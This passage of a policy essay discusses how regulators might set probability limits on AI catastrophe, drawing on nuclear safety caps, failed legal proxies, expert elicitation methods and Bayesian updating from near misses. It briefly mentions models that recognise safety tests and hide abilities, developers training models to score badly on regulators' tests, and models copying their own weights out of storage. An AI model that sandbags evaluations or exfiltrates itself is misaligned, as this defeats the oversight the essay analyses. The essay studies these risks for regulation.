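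Neither cap is absolute, and ONR would consider an exceptionally strong case for a better figure. But the caps put into practice Ord and colleagues' recommendation to allow for the chance that the analysis is wrong. An inspector can apply a cap without finding an error in the operator's calculation.

ONR also tells inspectors to be wary of operators who combine small amounts of credit from several weaker systems. If three control systems each fail one time in ten, an operator might multiply the rates and claim a combined failure rate of 1 in 1,000. ONR's guide limits the combined claim for such systems to about 1 in 10.

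AI companies also combine several imperfect safeguards, such as filters, account checks and monitoring, so a similar cap would be useful. Suppose a regulator didn't let a company claim that its software safeguards, taken together, fail less often than 1 time in 1,000. In the earlier example, a model that gives attackers a 1% chance of success would just meet the limit. A model that gives them a 50% chance would add 0.5% per year to the probability of an attack, which is 50 times the limit, and the company couldn't get it approved by claiming that its filter was nearly perfect. It would need another kind of protection, such as giving the model only to laboratories it had vetted in person.

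The caps may not be kept in their present form. In July 2026 ONR published a draft new edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, and the draft's principles on shared failures and programmable systems contain no numerical cap. The draft keeps the warning that the possibility of a shared failure, rather than the number of backups, limits how reliable a plant can be. ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) presents the new edition as a simplification that separates the main expectations from detailed guidance, and gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version. The cap of 1 in 10,000 for computers is in the separate guide for inspectors, which was due for review in December 2026.

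### Legal rules that failed because of bad proxies

Proxies have a poor record in technology law. LawAI's paper describes several rules that failed because lawmakers chose a proxy that stopped matching their purpose, or never matched it.

- **Music recorders.** In 1992 the US Congress required buyers of digital recorders to pay royalties, in the expectation that digital tape would become popular. The law's definition of a digital recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. People bought MP3 players instead, a court ruled that the law didn't cover them, and the law was obsolete within six years.
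- **Nuclear weapons in space.** A 1967 treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before it had completed a full circle.
- **Driverless cars.** Nevada's 2011 law on autonomous vehicles accidentally covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The state had to repeal and replace it.
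- **Supercomputers.** The US restricted exports of computers above a certain speed. It raised the limit from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2000, because foreign companies kept catching up. By then, anyone could link cheap computers together and exceed whatever limit the government chose, but the US kept using the measure until 2006.

The supercomputer example is the most worrying for AI, because compute thresholds work in almost the same way. LawAI points out that the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. As training becomes more efficient, models below a fixed compute threshold can do things that once required more compute than the threshold allows. A threshold that was conservative when the government set it can therefore become lax within a few years.

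Capability thresholds should last longer, since they concern what a model can do, regardless of how the company trained it. But they can go out of date too, for example if other tools make a previously harmless ability dangerous. The usual remedy is to revise the proxy regularly.

Companies can also design their products around a proxy. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. The government closed the gap with a new rule that took effect within a week, but companies had already had a year to sell the modified chips.

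An AI developer could lower its model's score on a biology test by removing papers about dangerous pathogens from the training data, which would also lower the risk. But it could instead train the model to answer the regulator's questions badly, which would lower only the score. Keeping the questions secret makes that harder. LawAI also recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, which would help a court see that a company had evaded the rule while technically complying with it.

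Even an honest developer can pass a regulator's tests while the risk grows. Kasirzadeh notes that attackers might combine several models that are each safe enough alone, and that people can make a model more capable after its release by giving it better tools or more time to work on a problem. A regulator that tests one model at a time, just before release, would miss both.

### What capability tests miss

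A model might do badly on a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers didn't know how to bring it out. Testers are much less likely to find a dangerous ability that isn't there. The errors therefore mostly understate the risk, so a raw test score is not a conservative proxy.

Kasirzadeh makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. The result depends on the testers' expertise and creativity, and attackers may have more of both. Once the model is public, attackers also far outnumber testers and will try things no tester thought of.

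Some models may also be able to recognise a test. AI companies have reported that their models sometimes write, during a safety test, that they are probably being tested. If a model could hide an ability whenever it recognised a test, running more tests would be of little use. The 3/*n* rule holds only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use, and otherwise 3,000 clean trials prove almost nothing.

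Kasirzadeh proposes that companies leave a margin by applying the stricter safety measures well before a model appears to need them. The EU's Code of Practice already requires a safety margin.

To set the margin for ordinary oversights, regulators could have a second team with more time and money test the same model and see how much more it finds. If the second team regularly raised the success rate from 5% to 15%, the regulator could assume that a first team's results are at least three times too low. But this doesn't work for a model that hides an ability on purpose, because it could hide the ability from both teams. Regulators then wouldn't know how large the error might be, so they couldn't tell whether a margin was conservative.

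### When caution adds up to a ban

The regulator could respond to all these problems by making pessimistic assumptions throughout. In the biological example, it could assume that there are 100 groups instead of ten, that they succeed ten times as often as the volunteers, and that every group gets past the filter. The upper bound would then be

100 × 0.1 = 10

successful attacks per year with the model's help.

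Under those assumptions, no company could meet the limit with a test of 300 volunteers, even if its model were useless to terrorists. The assumptions would also disqualify models that people have used for years without such an attack. That record is enough to reject an estimate of ten attacks a year, though it can't show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

Critics have made similar complaints about other industries. In its *Summary Response to Public Comments* on the cancer guidelines, EPA acknowledged a continuing concern about how conservative the result becomes when it combines several defaults. Commenters also wanted to know how much each default changed the estimate. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) found that British nuclear regulators often make "overly conservative and costly decisions" out of proportion to the risk. John Fingleton, who led the government taskforce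 behind the review, blames this partly on a system that punishes failure but can't reward success. The review calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, though it also names government indecision and weak industry incentives as causes.

ONR's 2026 draft moves in the direction Fingleton wants. It says inspectors should stop asking for improvements once the radiation dose to people outside a nuclear site is below 0.1 millisieverts per year, up from 0.02.

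A regulator can avoid much of the excess by adding a single margin at the end. Suppose the risk estimate is the product of five inputs, and each has a 5% chance of being more than three times its best estimate. If the regulator triples every input, the result is 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 times the best estimate, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes a limit of about 1 in 2.4 million. But it is very unlikely that all five inputs are so far off in the same direction. If the errors are independent and their logarithms follow a normal distribution, there is only a 5% chance that the true product is more than

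3<sup>√5</sup> ≈ 12

times the best estimate. By tripling every input, the regulator would make the rule about 20 times stricter than it needs to be for 95% confidence.

The smaller margin is safe only if the errors are independent and the regulator knows roughly how large they are. If all five inputs depend on the same mistaken theory, they could be wrong together, and 243 would be closer to the right margin than 12.

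### Making the estimate once, in public

The most serious objection is that a regulator can't choose a conservative proxy without the probability estimate it lacks. In the biological example, the rule about volunteers and filters depends on there being at most ten groups. If there are 100, the same rule allows ten times as much risk as the government intended.

The regulator might also need other numbers that it doesn't have. Suppose it limits how much a model improves each step of an attack, which small trials can measure. If an attempt without AI has a 1 in 1 million chance of success, a model can multiply that chance by 11 before adding more than 1 in 100,000. If the attack has five steps, the model can multiply each step's success rate by about 1.6. At a step where 30% of volunteers succeed unaided, the limit would be 48%, and a trial with 300 people can tell those rates apart.

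But if the chance without AI is 1 in 1,000, a relative increase of only 1% adds 1 in 100,000, and no feasible trial could detect that. Whether the rule is practical would therefore depend on the chance without AI, which nobody has measured.

Defenders of proxies can reply that the regulator has to make this estimate only once, when it writes the rule, and can publish its assumptions for companies and their critics to challenge. If a model later fails the test, the company can dispute how the inspector ran the test, but it can't reopen the question of how many terrorist groups there are. The approach also limits motivated reasoning. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, which is harder to do if the regulator fixed the limit before anyone knew which models would exceed it.

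This reply works as a defence of enforcement, because the regulator can enforce a fixed test even if its original estimate was poor. But a poor estimate does more damage when the regulator relies on it for every case. If the estimate is ten times too low, every model that passes the test could carry ten times the intended risk.

Making the estimate in public can also be slow. The EPA proposed revisions to its cancer guidelines in 1996 and finished them in 2005, after three reviews by its science advisers and several rounds of public comment. It used a 1999 draft as interim guidance. An AI regulator would probably need interim figures too, since companies would release many generations of models in nine years.

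The reply is most convincing for deliberate misuse, where the regulator can at least count attempts, test volunteers and argue about an upper bound. For loss of control, it has no equivalent of the ten groups. It could enforce one of Russell's red lines, such as the ban on systems that copy themselves. But it can't calculate how copying relates to a limit of 1 in 100 million per year, so it couldn't tell the public that a model which never copied itself was below that limit.

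## Expert elicitation: using structured judgment as the official estimate

A regulator can ask people who study AI risk how likely they think it is that an AI system will escape human control, since it can't count escapes that haven't happened. The law could prescribe how to choose these experts, question them and combine their answers, and the regulator would compare the result with the legal limit. Developers would know the method in advance, and nobody could accuse the regulator of picking a convenient estimate afterwards.

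On this reply, premise 3 is false because the elicitation procedure would itself be the accepted method. Engineers, volcanologists and ecologists already use such procedures when they lack data. But a procedure can support a probability threshold only if it gives roughly the same answer whoever runs it and that answer is close enough to the truth.

### The IDEA protocol

Most of these procedures descend from the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered, and then answer again. One descendant, called IDEA ("investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate"), began with requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

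1. The organisers write questions that specify the place, period and unit, and recruit about 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds.
2. Each expert looks into the questions and answers them privately. For a quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the two extremes.
3. An analyst converts the ranges to a common confidence level and shows everyone the answers under code names. If someone's best guess is 10 and their lowest value is 6, with 60% confidence, the analyst stretches the lower end to 10 − 4 × (90/60) = 4 for a 90% range.
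4. A facilitator leads a discussion of why some answers are high and others low. The aim is to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The experts don't have to agree.
5. Each expert answers again, privately.
6. The analyst averages the second set of answers.

In one exercise, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one said 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After a discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14, so the discussion removed nearly all of the error, but the final estimate was still more than twice the true figure.

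For the probability of a single event, the organisers ask only for a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess. The protocol's designers left out the confidence level because people find it hard to say how sure they are of their own degree of belief. A regulator that wanted a 95% upper bound on the probability of catastrophe would therefore have to add the confidence question back.

Hemming and colleagues say that a good procedure doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Where nobody can check the forecasts, they think the best safeguard is to test the experts on other questions.

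### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke built a method around such tests, called the "classical model." Scientists used it to support decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

Each expert answers the questions of interest and also "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the example of asking about vaccination rates a month before the official report comes out. For each question, the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, and if the expert is well calibrated, the true answer falls in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

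The calibration score measures how far the expert's record departs from those shares. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the *N* seed questions on which the truth fell into interval *i*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the expected share, the discrepancy is

*D* = Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* ln(*s<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*)

and the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2*ND*. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

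Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions, with errors split evenly between too high and too low. If the truth falls outside the expert's 90% range on two questions, as expected for a well-calibrated expert, the score is 1. With six misses the score is about 0.10, and with ten it is about 0.00014.

The information score rewards narrow ranges:

information = Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln(*p<sub>i</sub>* / *r<sub>i</sub>*)

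where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of the question's whole plausible range that interval *i* covers. If the plausible range is 0 to 100, an expert who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who gives 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. The analyst averages this over the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. In these examples, giving narrower ranges multiplies an expert's weight by five, but missing ten times instead of twice divides it by about 7,000. Experts therefore can't gain much by sounding more certain than they are.

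Structured judgment has an unusually good record for a method that relies on opinion. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts had a calibration score below 5%, which is a strong reason not to take surveyed experts' confidence at face value.

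To test whether the weights helped on new questions, Cooke and his co-authors set them using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored both panels on the rest. The weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 42 of the 49 studies because it gave narrower ranges, but its average calibration score was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54. A regulator mostly needs an upper bound that the true value doesn't exceed, so it might do just as well with equal weights.

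They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration would be in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It was there in 20, so some people are better than others at judging how much they don't know.

However, the weights can be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the researchers recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight on at least one set, and seven of those eight had weights ranging from 0 to 100%. If a developer's licence depended on the result, its lawyers would challenge the choice of seed questions.

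### Earthquake hazard at American reactors

The NRC turns the judgments of its earthquake experts into safety requirements. A reactor in the eastern United States has to withstand shaking that might occur once in 10,000 years or less often, but seismometers have existed for little more than a century. In the 1980s two large studies, one for the regulator and one for the power industry, consulted experts about the same sites and got very different answers. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) examined the problem and wrote guidance on using experts, which the NRC says provided the framework for many studies over the next 15 years. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised this guidance.

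SSHAC studies differ from a poll. In the more elaborate ones, a team collects the data and the competing models, and hears from each model's supporters at workshops. It then gives the models weights meant to represent the full range of technically defensible views. A separate panel of reviewers follows the work from the start and can challenge both the process and the reasoning. SSHAC studies have four levels, and the higher levels involve more people and more review.

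NRC regulations require applicants to account for uncertainty in the earthquake hazard, and NRC guidance accepts SSHAC studies as a way to do this. After the Fukushima accident, the NRC told American nuclear plants to reassess their earthquake hazard, and plants in the western states used the third of the four SSHAC levels. The estimated hazard helps determine how much shaking a new plant must be able to withstand, and an inspector can check the design against that requirement.

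So a regulator can make the output of an expert process binding, at least as an input to a design rule. But earthquake experts argue about models fitted to shared data. Instruments record small earthquakes all the time, and geologists can find traces of large ones from thousands of years ago. A SSHAC team assessing loss of control of AI could use the same workshops and review process, but it would have far less evidence to work with.

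### SaferAI's cyberattack models

SaferAI began by estimating a single probability, that a cybercrime group successfully develops and deploys malware. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes how researchers did this using the IDEA protocol. They showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task that an imagined AI model could solve from Cybench, a set of hacking problems, and asked how much the group would benefit from access to the model. Then they repeated the question with harder tasks. A regulator could use the answers as a table for converting each new model's Cybench score into a probability, without consulting the experts again.

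In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) extended this to whole attacks. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. If 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, and 5% of attempts succeed and cause $1 million in damage each, the expected damage is $100 million a year.

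Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 experts. Nine agreed to take part, but had time for only one of these kinds, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Even that required up to 50 estimates per person in each of two rounds. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

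For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the model with the human panel, its probabilities were within 6% of the panel's on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the panel's estimate of how much AI raised the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. For espionage by the most capable states, the model's answers implied that current AI made attacks less damaging, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to how the model handled uncertainty.

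They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, even though cyberattacks are the kind of AI catastrophe with the most evidence. The results are more useful for locating disagreement. The human experts differed much more about quantities than about probabilities, so a government that wanted a better estimate could start by collecting data on how many attackers there are and how much damage they do.

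### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute has produced the largest elicitation on AI and biological weapons. It had earlier run a 2022 tournament on human extinction with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and the two groups' final median forecasts of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight.

The newer study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covered a more limited harm. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

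A regulator could use these answers. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year in the earlier biological example. The experts also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies kept their models proprietary and hard to misuse and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. Even with these safeguards, the added risk would be ten times the limit.

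Most of the participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. If the experts meant what they said, their estimate for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5%. A few months later the institute asked a panel of 77 people about a very similar outbreak, and the median was again 0.3%. The panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that a regulator shouldn't rely on experts' predictions of how a test result would change their estimates.

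The second panel also forecast the result of an experiment, so this is one of the few cases where a panel's forecasts can be checked. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

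Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help a novice in the lab. A regulator couldn't correct both errors by shifting every estimate in the same direction.

### Separating the story from the odds

An expert panel can only assess the scenarios it is given. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central problem with AI risk, since there may be many possible catastrophes that nobody has thought of. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat.

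Assigning different people to write the scenarios and estimate their probabilities is meant to control two opposite mistakes. Analysts who rely on past events will miss new kinds of disaster, so the writers' job is to imagine them. But someone who has spent a month on a frightening scenario may come to think it likely, so someone else should estimate its probability.

This proposal is modeled on an exercise that the US government already requires of insurers. In one version, insurers have to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a stated time and in a stated wind. The exercise is a precedent for only half of the proposal, because insurers are told to assume the attack happens and don't have to estimate its probability, which regulators would need to apply a probability threshold.

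Adding up the results also creates a problem. Suppose the writers produce 50 separate scenarios and the underwriters give each a probability of 1 in a million per year. The total is about 1 in 20,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the writers then think of 100 more scenarios that are equally likely, the total rises to about 1 in 6,700 and the developer is in breach, although its AI system hasn't changed. The second total may well be closer to the truth, but the developer could reasonably complain that it had broken the law because the writers thought of more scenarios.

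### Five experts and three averages

Even if everyone accepts the panel and its answers, the regulator has to turn them into one number. Suppose five experts put the annual probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the limit is 0.1%. The result depends on the formula:

| Formula | Estimate | If the lowest answer were 1 in a trillion | If the highest answer were 1 in 2 |
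| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.2% (limit broken) | 2.2% | 10.2% |
| Geometric mean | 0.025% (limit met) | 0.0016% | 0.035% |
| Median | 0.01% (limit met) | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The developer is either 22 times over the limit, four times under it or ten times under it.

The arithmetic mean is the right formula if each of the five experts is equally likely to have the right theory, just as the chance of winning a lottery picked at random from five is the average of the five chances. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are estimating the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The median is the hardest to manipulate, because one person with an extreme view can't move it far.

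Disagreements about AI catastrophe seem to be mostly about whose theory is right, which favours the arithmetic mean. But with that mean, a single answer above 0.5% on a panel of five puts the developer over the limit, whatever the other four experts answer. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, since a single answer of zero makes the estimate zero.

The formula for combining experts' estimates matters even for questions with known answers. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their median answers was 533. When the analysts averaged the experts' whole probability distributions and took the median, they got close to the true figure of 200. Averaging the experts' answers directly can also produce ranges that none of them believes. If one expert is 90% sure that a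 number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6.

Hemming and colleagues acknowledge the evidence against averaging the ends of experts' ranges, but recommend it for now because participants understand it. Specialists haven't settled on a formula for combining estimates about starfish and beef, so a government can't expect them to agree on one for AI.

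The usual remedy, which Cooke's method requires, is for everyone to commit to a formula before they see any answers. A developer could then no longer complain that the regulator had picked the average to suit its own case. But the formula also affects how strict the limit is. In this example, switching from the geometric to the arithmetic mean has about the same effect as making the limit 88 times lower, so parliament should probably choose the formula as well as the limit.

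### Whether skill carries over to rare catastrophes

Cooke's weights would let the regulator rely mainly on experts who did well on the seed questions, but this reduces the problem only if their skill carries over to the question of interest. Hanea and Nane call this one of the method's main assumptions and recommend seed questions from the same field and in the same format. They cite two studies in which people who were good at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other.

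The laboratory experiment allows a rough test for AI, and the people who forecast its result best still disagreed widely about the probability of a major outbreak in 2028. Before they knew the result, the 77 forecasters gave estimates of that probability with a lower quartile of 0.005% and an upper quartile of 1%, a factor of 200. Among the 15 who had forecast the experiment best, the quartiles were 0.01% and 0.725%, a factor of about 70. Their median was 0.18%, against 0.3% for the whole group.

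After learning the experiment's result and seeing each other's forecasts, participants gave a notably narrower range of estimates, and the median fell to 0.2%. This is encouraging for using elicitation alongside experiments, although seeing other people's forecasts can also make estimates converge.

The group with the best record also varies by subject. Superforecasters came closest in the laboratory experiment, with a median forecast of 16% for the group with AI, while virologists were furthest off at 40%. But in October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had missed by the most. AI experts had done better, though they too had expected slower progress. The choice of seed questions could therefore decide whose view of catastrophe becomes official, because Cooke's method might favour superforecasters if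 the questions were about laboratory work and AI experts if they were about AI progress.

Structured judgment also has trouble with very small probabilities. The 49 studies had about 12 seed questions each, enough to show that outcomes an expert considers 1-in-20 surprises happen far too often, but far too few to test forecasts as low as 1 in 10,000. Hanea and Nane mention that experts sometimes give 0% as their 5th percentile for an extreme quantity, and that analysts then add a tiny number such as 10<sup>−8</sup> to make the calculation work. As a probability, that is 1 in 100 million, the same as Russell's limit.

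AI systems might make panels much cheaper to run. On questions from May to August 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus found a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A regulator could soon run a thousand AI forecasters on every new model. But the answers to the Metaculus questions arrived within months, and a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake. In SaferAI's study, the five simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did. It would also be odd to ask an AI system for the probability that AI systems are deceiving people, because its answer could itself be deceptive.

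### Who would choose the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's concerned and sceptical groups gave probabilities of existential catastrophe that differed by a factor of about 170. A minister who could appoint either group as the official panel would in effect be choosing the estimate.

A small panel's estimate could depend heavily on who happens to be selected. If a regulator drew five people at random from forecasters like the 77 in the outbreak survey, there would be about a 10% chance that the panel's median was 0.005% or lower, and the same chance that it was 1% or higher. With 15 people, each chance falls to about 2%. This favors large panels, but SaferAI had trouble getting even nine experts.

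Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor guides to who will make good estimates. They advise organisers to recruit anyone who understands the questions and to look for variety. This advice suits a starfish survey, where nobody has much to gain from the answer, but many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies whose products the panel would be judging, and others have built careers on warning about the technology.

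A government could limit its own influence over the expert panel by letting developers and their critics each nominate candidates, choosing members by lot from those who pass a test on seed questions, and publishing each member's reasoning. Developers would then find it hard to call the panel rigged, though they could still object that its estimate was a guess.

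## Periodic recalibration: starting with a provisional number and revising it

A government could set a rough limit now and correct it as evidence comes in. Developers would have to comply with the current version, and the regulator would revise it on fixed dates, or sooner after a serious incident. On this view, premise 2 is too strong, because the method's error has to become small eventually but not from the first day.

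### Revising the estimate, the proxy or the threshold

In the earlier biological example, the threshold was an added risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the proxy was the pair of tests on volunteers and the company's filter, and the estimate behind it assumed ten groups a year.

Suppose intelligence agencies now find 20 groups. The estimated risk from a model that just passes the test doubles to 1 in 5,000. To keep the same threshold, the regulator has to tighten the proxy, for example by requiring twice as many attempts on the filter without a leak. The government could instead leave the test unchanged and accept a risk of 1 in 5,000, but that would raise the threshold.

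Setting a new threshold is a political decision, because evidence about terrorists cannot settle how much danger the public should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Counting terrorist groups and designing tests are mostly technical tasks, but someone has to decide whose forecasts go into the estimate, and the margin in a test determines whether errors harm companies or the public. An agency that loosens a test without new evidence about the risk has changed the threshold, even if it calls the revision something else.

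Researchers have proposed tools for the technical part. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading to it. An analyst who learned that AI-written phishing emails fool more people than expected could change that probability and recalculate the rest. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) links benchmark scores to the inputs of a risk model, so new evidence about the link would change the score a regulator allows. But it finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number, so a regulator would have to get its provisional figure elsewhere.

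### What five years without a catastrophe teach

Suppose the regulator's provisional estimate is that AI causes catastrophes at an expected rate of 1% per year, and that it is very unsure of this. It can represent that belief with an exponential prior, a distribution that treats low rates as more likely than high ones but doesn't rule out high ones. If the true rate is constant, the expected annual rate after *t* years without a catastrophe is

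1 / (100 + *t*)

which is about 0.95% after five years. The regulator would need a century without a catastrophe to halve its estimate.

A record without catastrophes settles disagreements between experts just as slowly. In the earlier example of a 1 in 10,000 limit, the most pessimistic team put the annual risk at 1 in 10. If that team were right, there would still be a 59% chance of five years without a catastrophe. It would take 29 years without one to reject the team's estimate at the usual 5% level, and about 3,000 to reject an estimate of 1 in 1,000, which is still ten times the limit.

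These figures also assume the systems stay the same, but companies replace their models within months. The regulator could allow for this by giving each year's evidence half the weight of the next year's. Even an endless record without a catastrophe would then count as only two years of evidence, and the estimate would never fall below 0.98%.

### What near misses teach

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so a regulator can learn from them faster. For example, an AI model might copy itself to an outside computer, and staff might delete the copy before it did any harm.

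Suppose the regulator expects two near misses a year and thinks each has a 1 in 100 chance of escalating into a catastrophe. The expected annual rate of catastrophe is then 2%. A gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 1 can represent the regulator's uncertainty about the number of near misses. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate, and the update is simple: add the near misses to the shape and the years to the rate. If the regulator sees ten near misses in a year, it should expect

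(2 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 6

a year from then on, and the expected annual rate of catastrophe rises to 6%.

So one bad year triples the estimate, whereas five quiet years in the previous example reduced it by about 5%. The estimate triples whatever the escalation chance is, but the 6% figure depends on that chance. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000, the rate has risen from 0.02% to 0.06%. The ten near misses provide little evidence about which escalation chance is right. If none of them escalated, the regulator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 26%.

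The calculation also assumes that near misses happen independently, that companies report all of them, and that next year's systems resemble this year's. If companies had been reporting one near miss in five and then began reporting every one, the count would rise from two to ten even if the danger stayed the same. Fining companies for near misses would also give them a reason to report fewer.

A year with no near misses would mislead the regulator in the other direction. The expected rate of catastrophe would fall from 2% to 1% whether the systems had become safer or better at hiding what they do.

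### How the NRC analyses accident precursors

American nuclear regulators have the most developed system for learning from near misses. The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program began in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). Its main purpose was to assess the risk from all operating plants together, rather than from each one. It works in four steps:

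1. Plants report faults and unusual events, and inspectors add their own findings.
2. NRC staff screen out minor cases, such as a failed component that leaves enough backups working.
3. For the rest, analysts enter the failures that actually happened into a model of how accidents unfold. They then calculate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage.
4. If an event or fault contributed at least a 1 in a million chance of core damage, it generally counts as a precursor. At 1 in 1,000 or more, it is a "significant" one.

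In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost power from the grid. It shut down automatically, and its backup generators and pumps started. The NRC estimated that such an event had a 4 in a million probability of ending in core damage. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists it as one of ten precursors for the year. Staff identified nine of them from 165 reports, 24 of which they analysed in detail, and the tenth came from an inspection.

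The NRC therefore calculates a separate chance of escalation for each near miss, using data on how often generators and pumps fail, rather than guessing one figure for all of them. This matters because two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk from all 74. A regulator that only counted near misses, as in the gamma example, would give those two no more weight than the others.

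Precursors also gave the NRC a safety goal it could check. NRC (1999) records a target of no more than one significant precursor a year across the industry. In *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 26 precursors above the 1 in 1,000 level between 1969 and 2005, or about two every three years. They came from 63,005 events and conditions the programme evaluated.

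An AI regulator could copy the reporting and screening, but it couldn't yet do the third step. To calculate the chance of escalation after a model copied itself, an analyst would have to know what the copy would have done next and which defences would have stopped it. Reactors also change slowly. Hunter reports no new ways for components to fail, and no change in the likelihood or effects of accident sequences. But an analysis of one AI model might not apply to its successor six months later.

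### Incident reports and review dates in EU law

The EU has some of the machinery for recalibration. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that has signed the Code must normally report a serious incident to the AI Office within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
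- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights.

The five-day category includes cases where a model copies its own weights (the numbers that define it) out of secure storage. This important kind of near miss for loss of control has a reporting deadline, but most others don't. A company must reassess its safety framework after a near miss that probably shows an unacceptable risk, and must update its report on a model if the near miss seriously undermines its argument that the model is safe. The AI Office may therefore not hear of a near miss that the company considers unimportant.

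| What can change | Who revises it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
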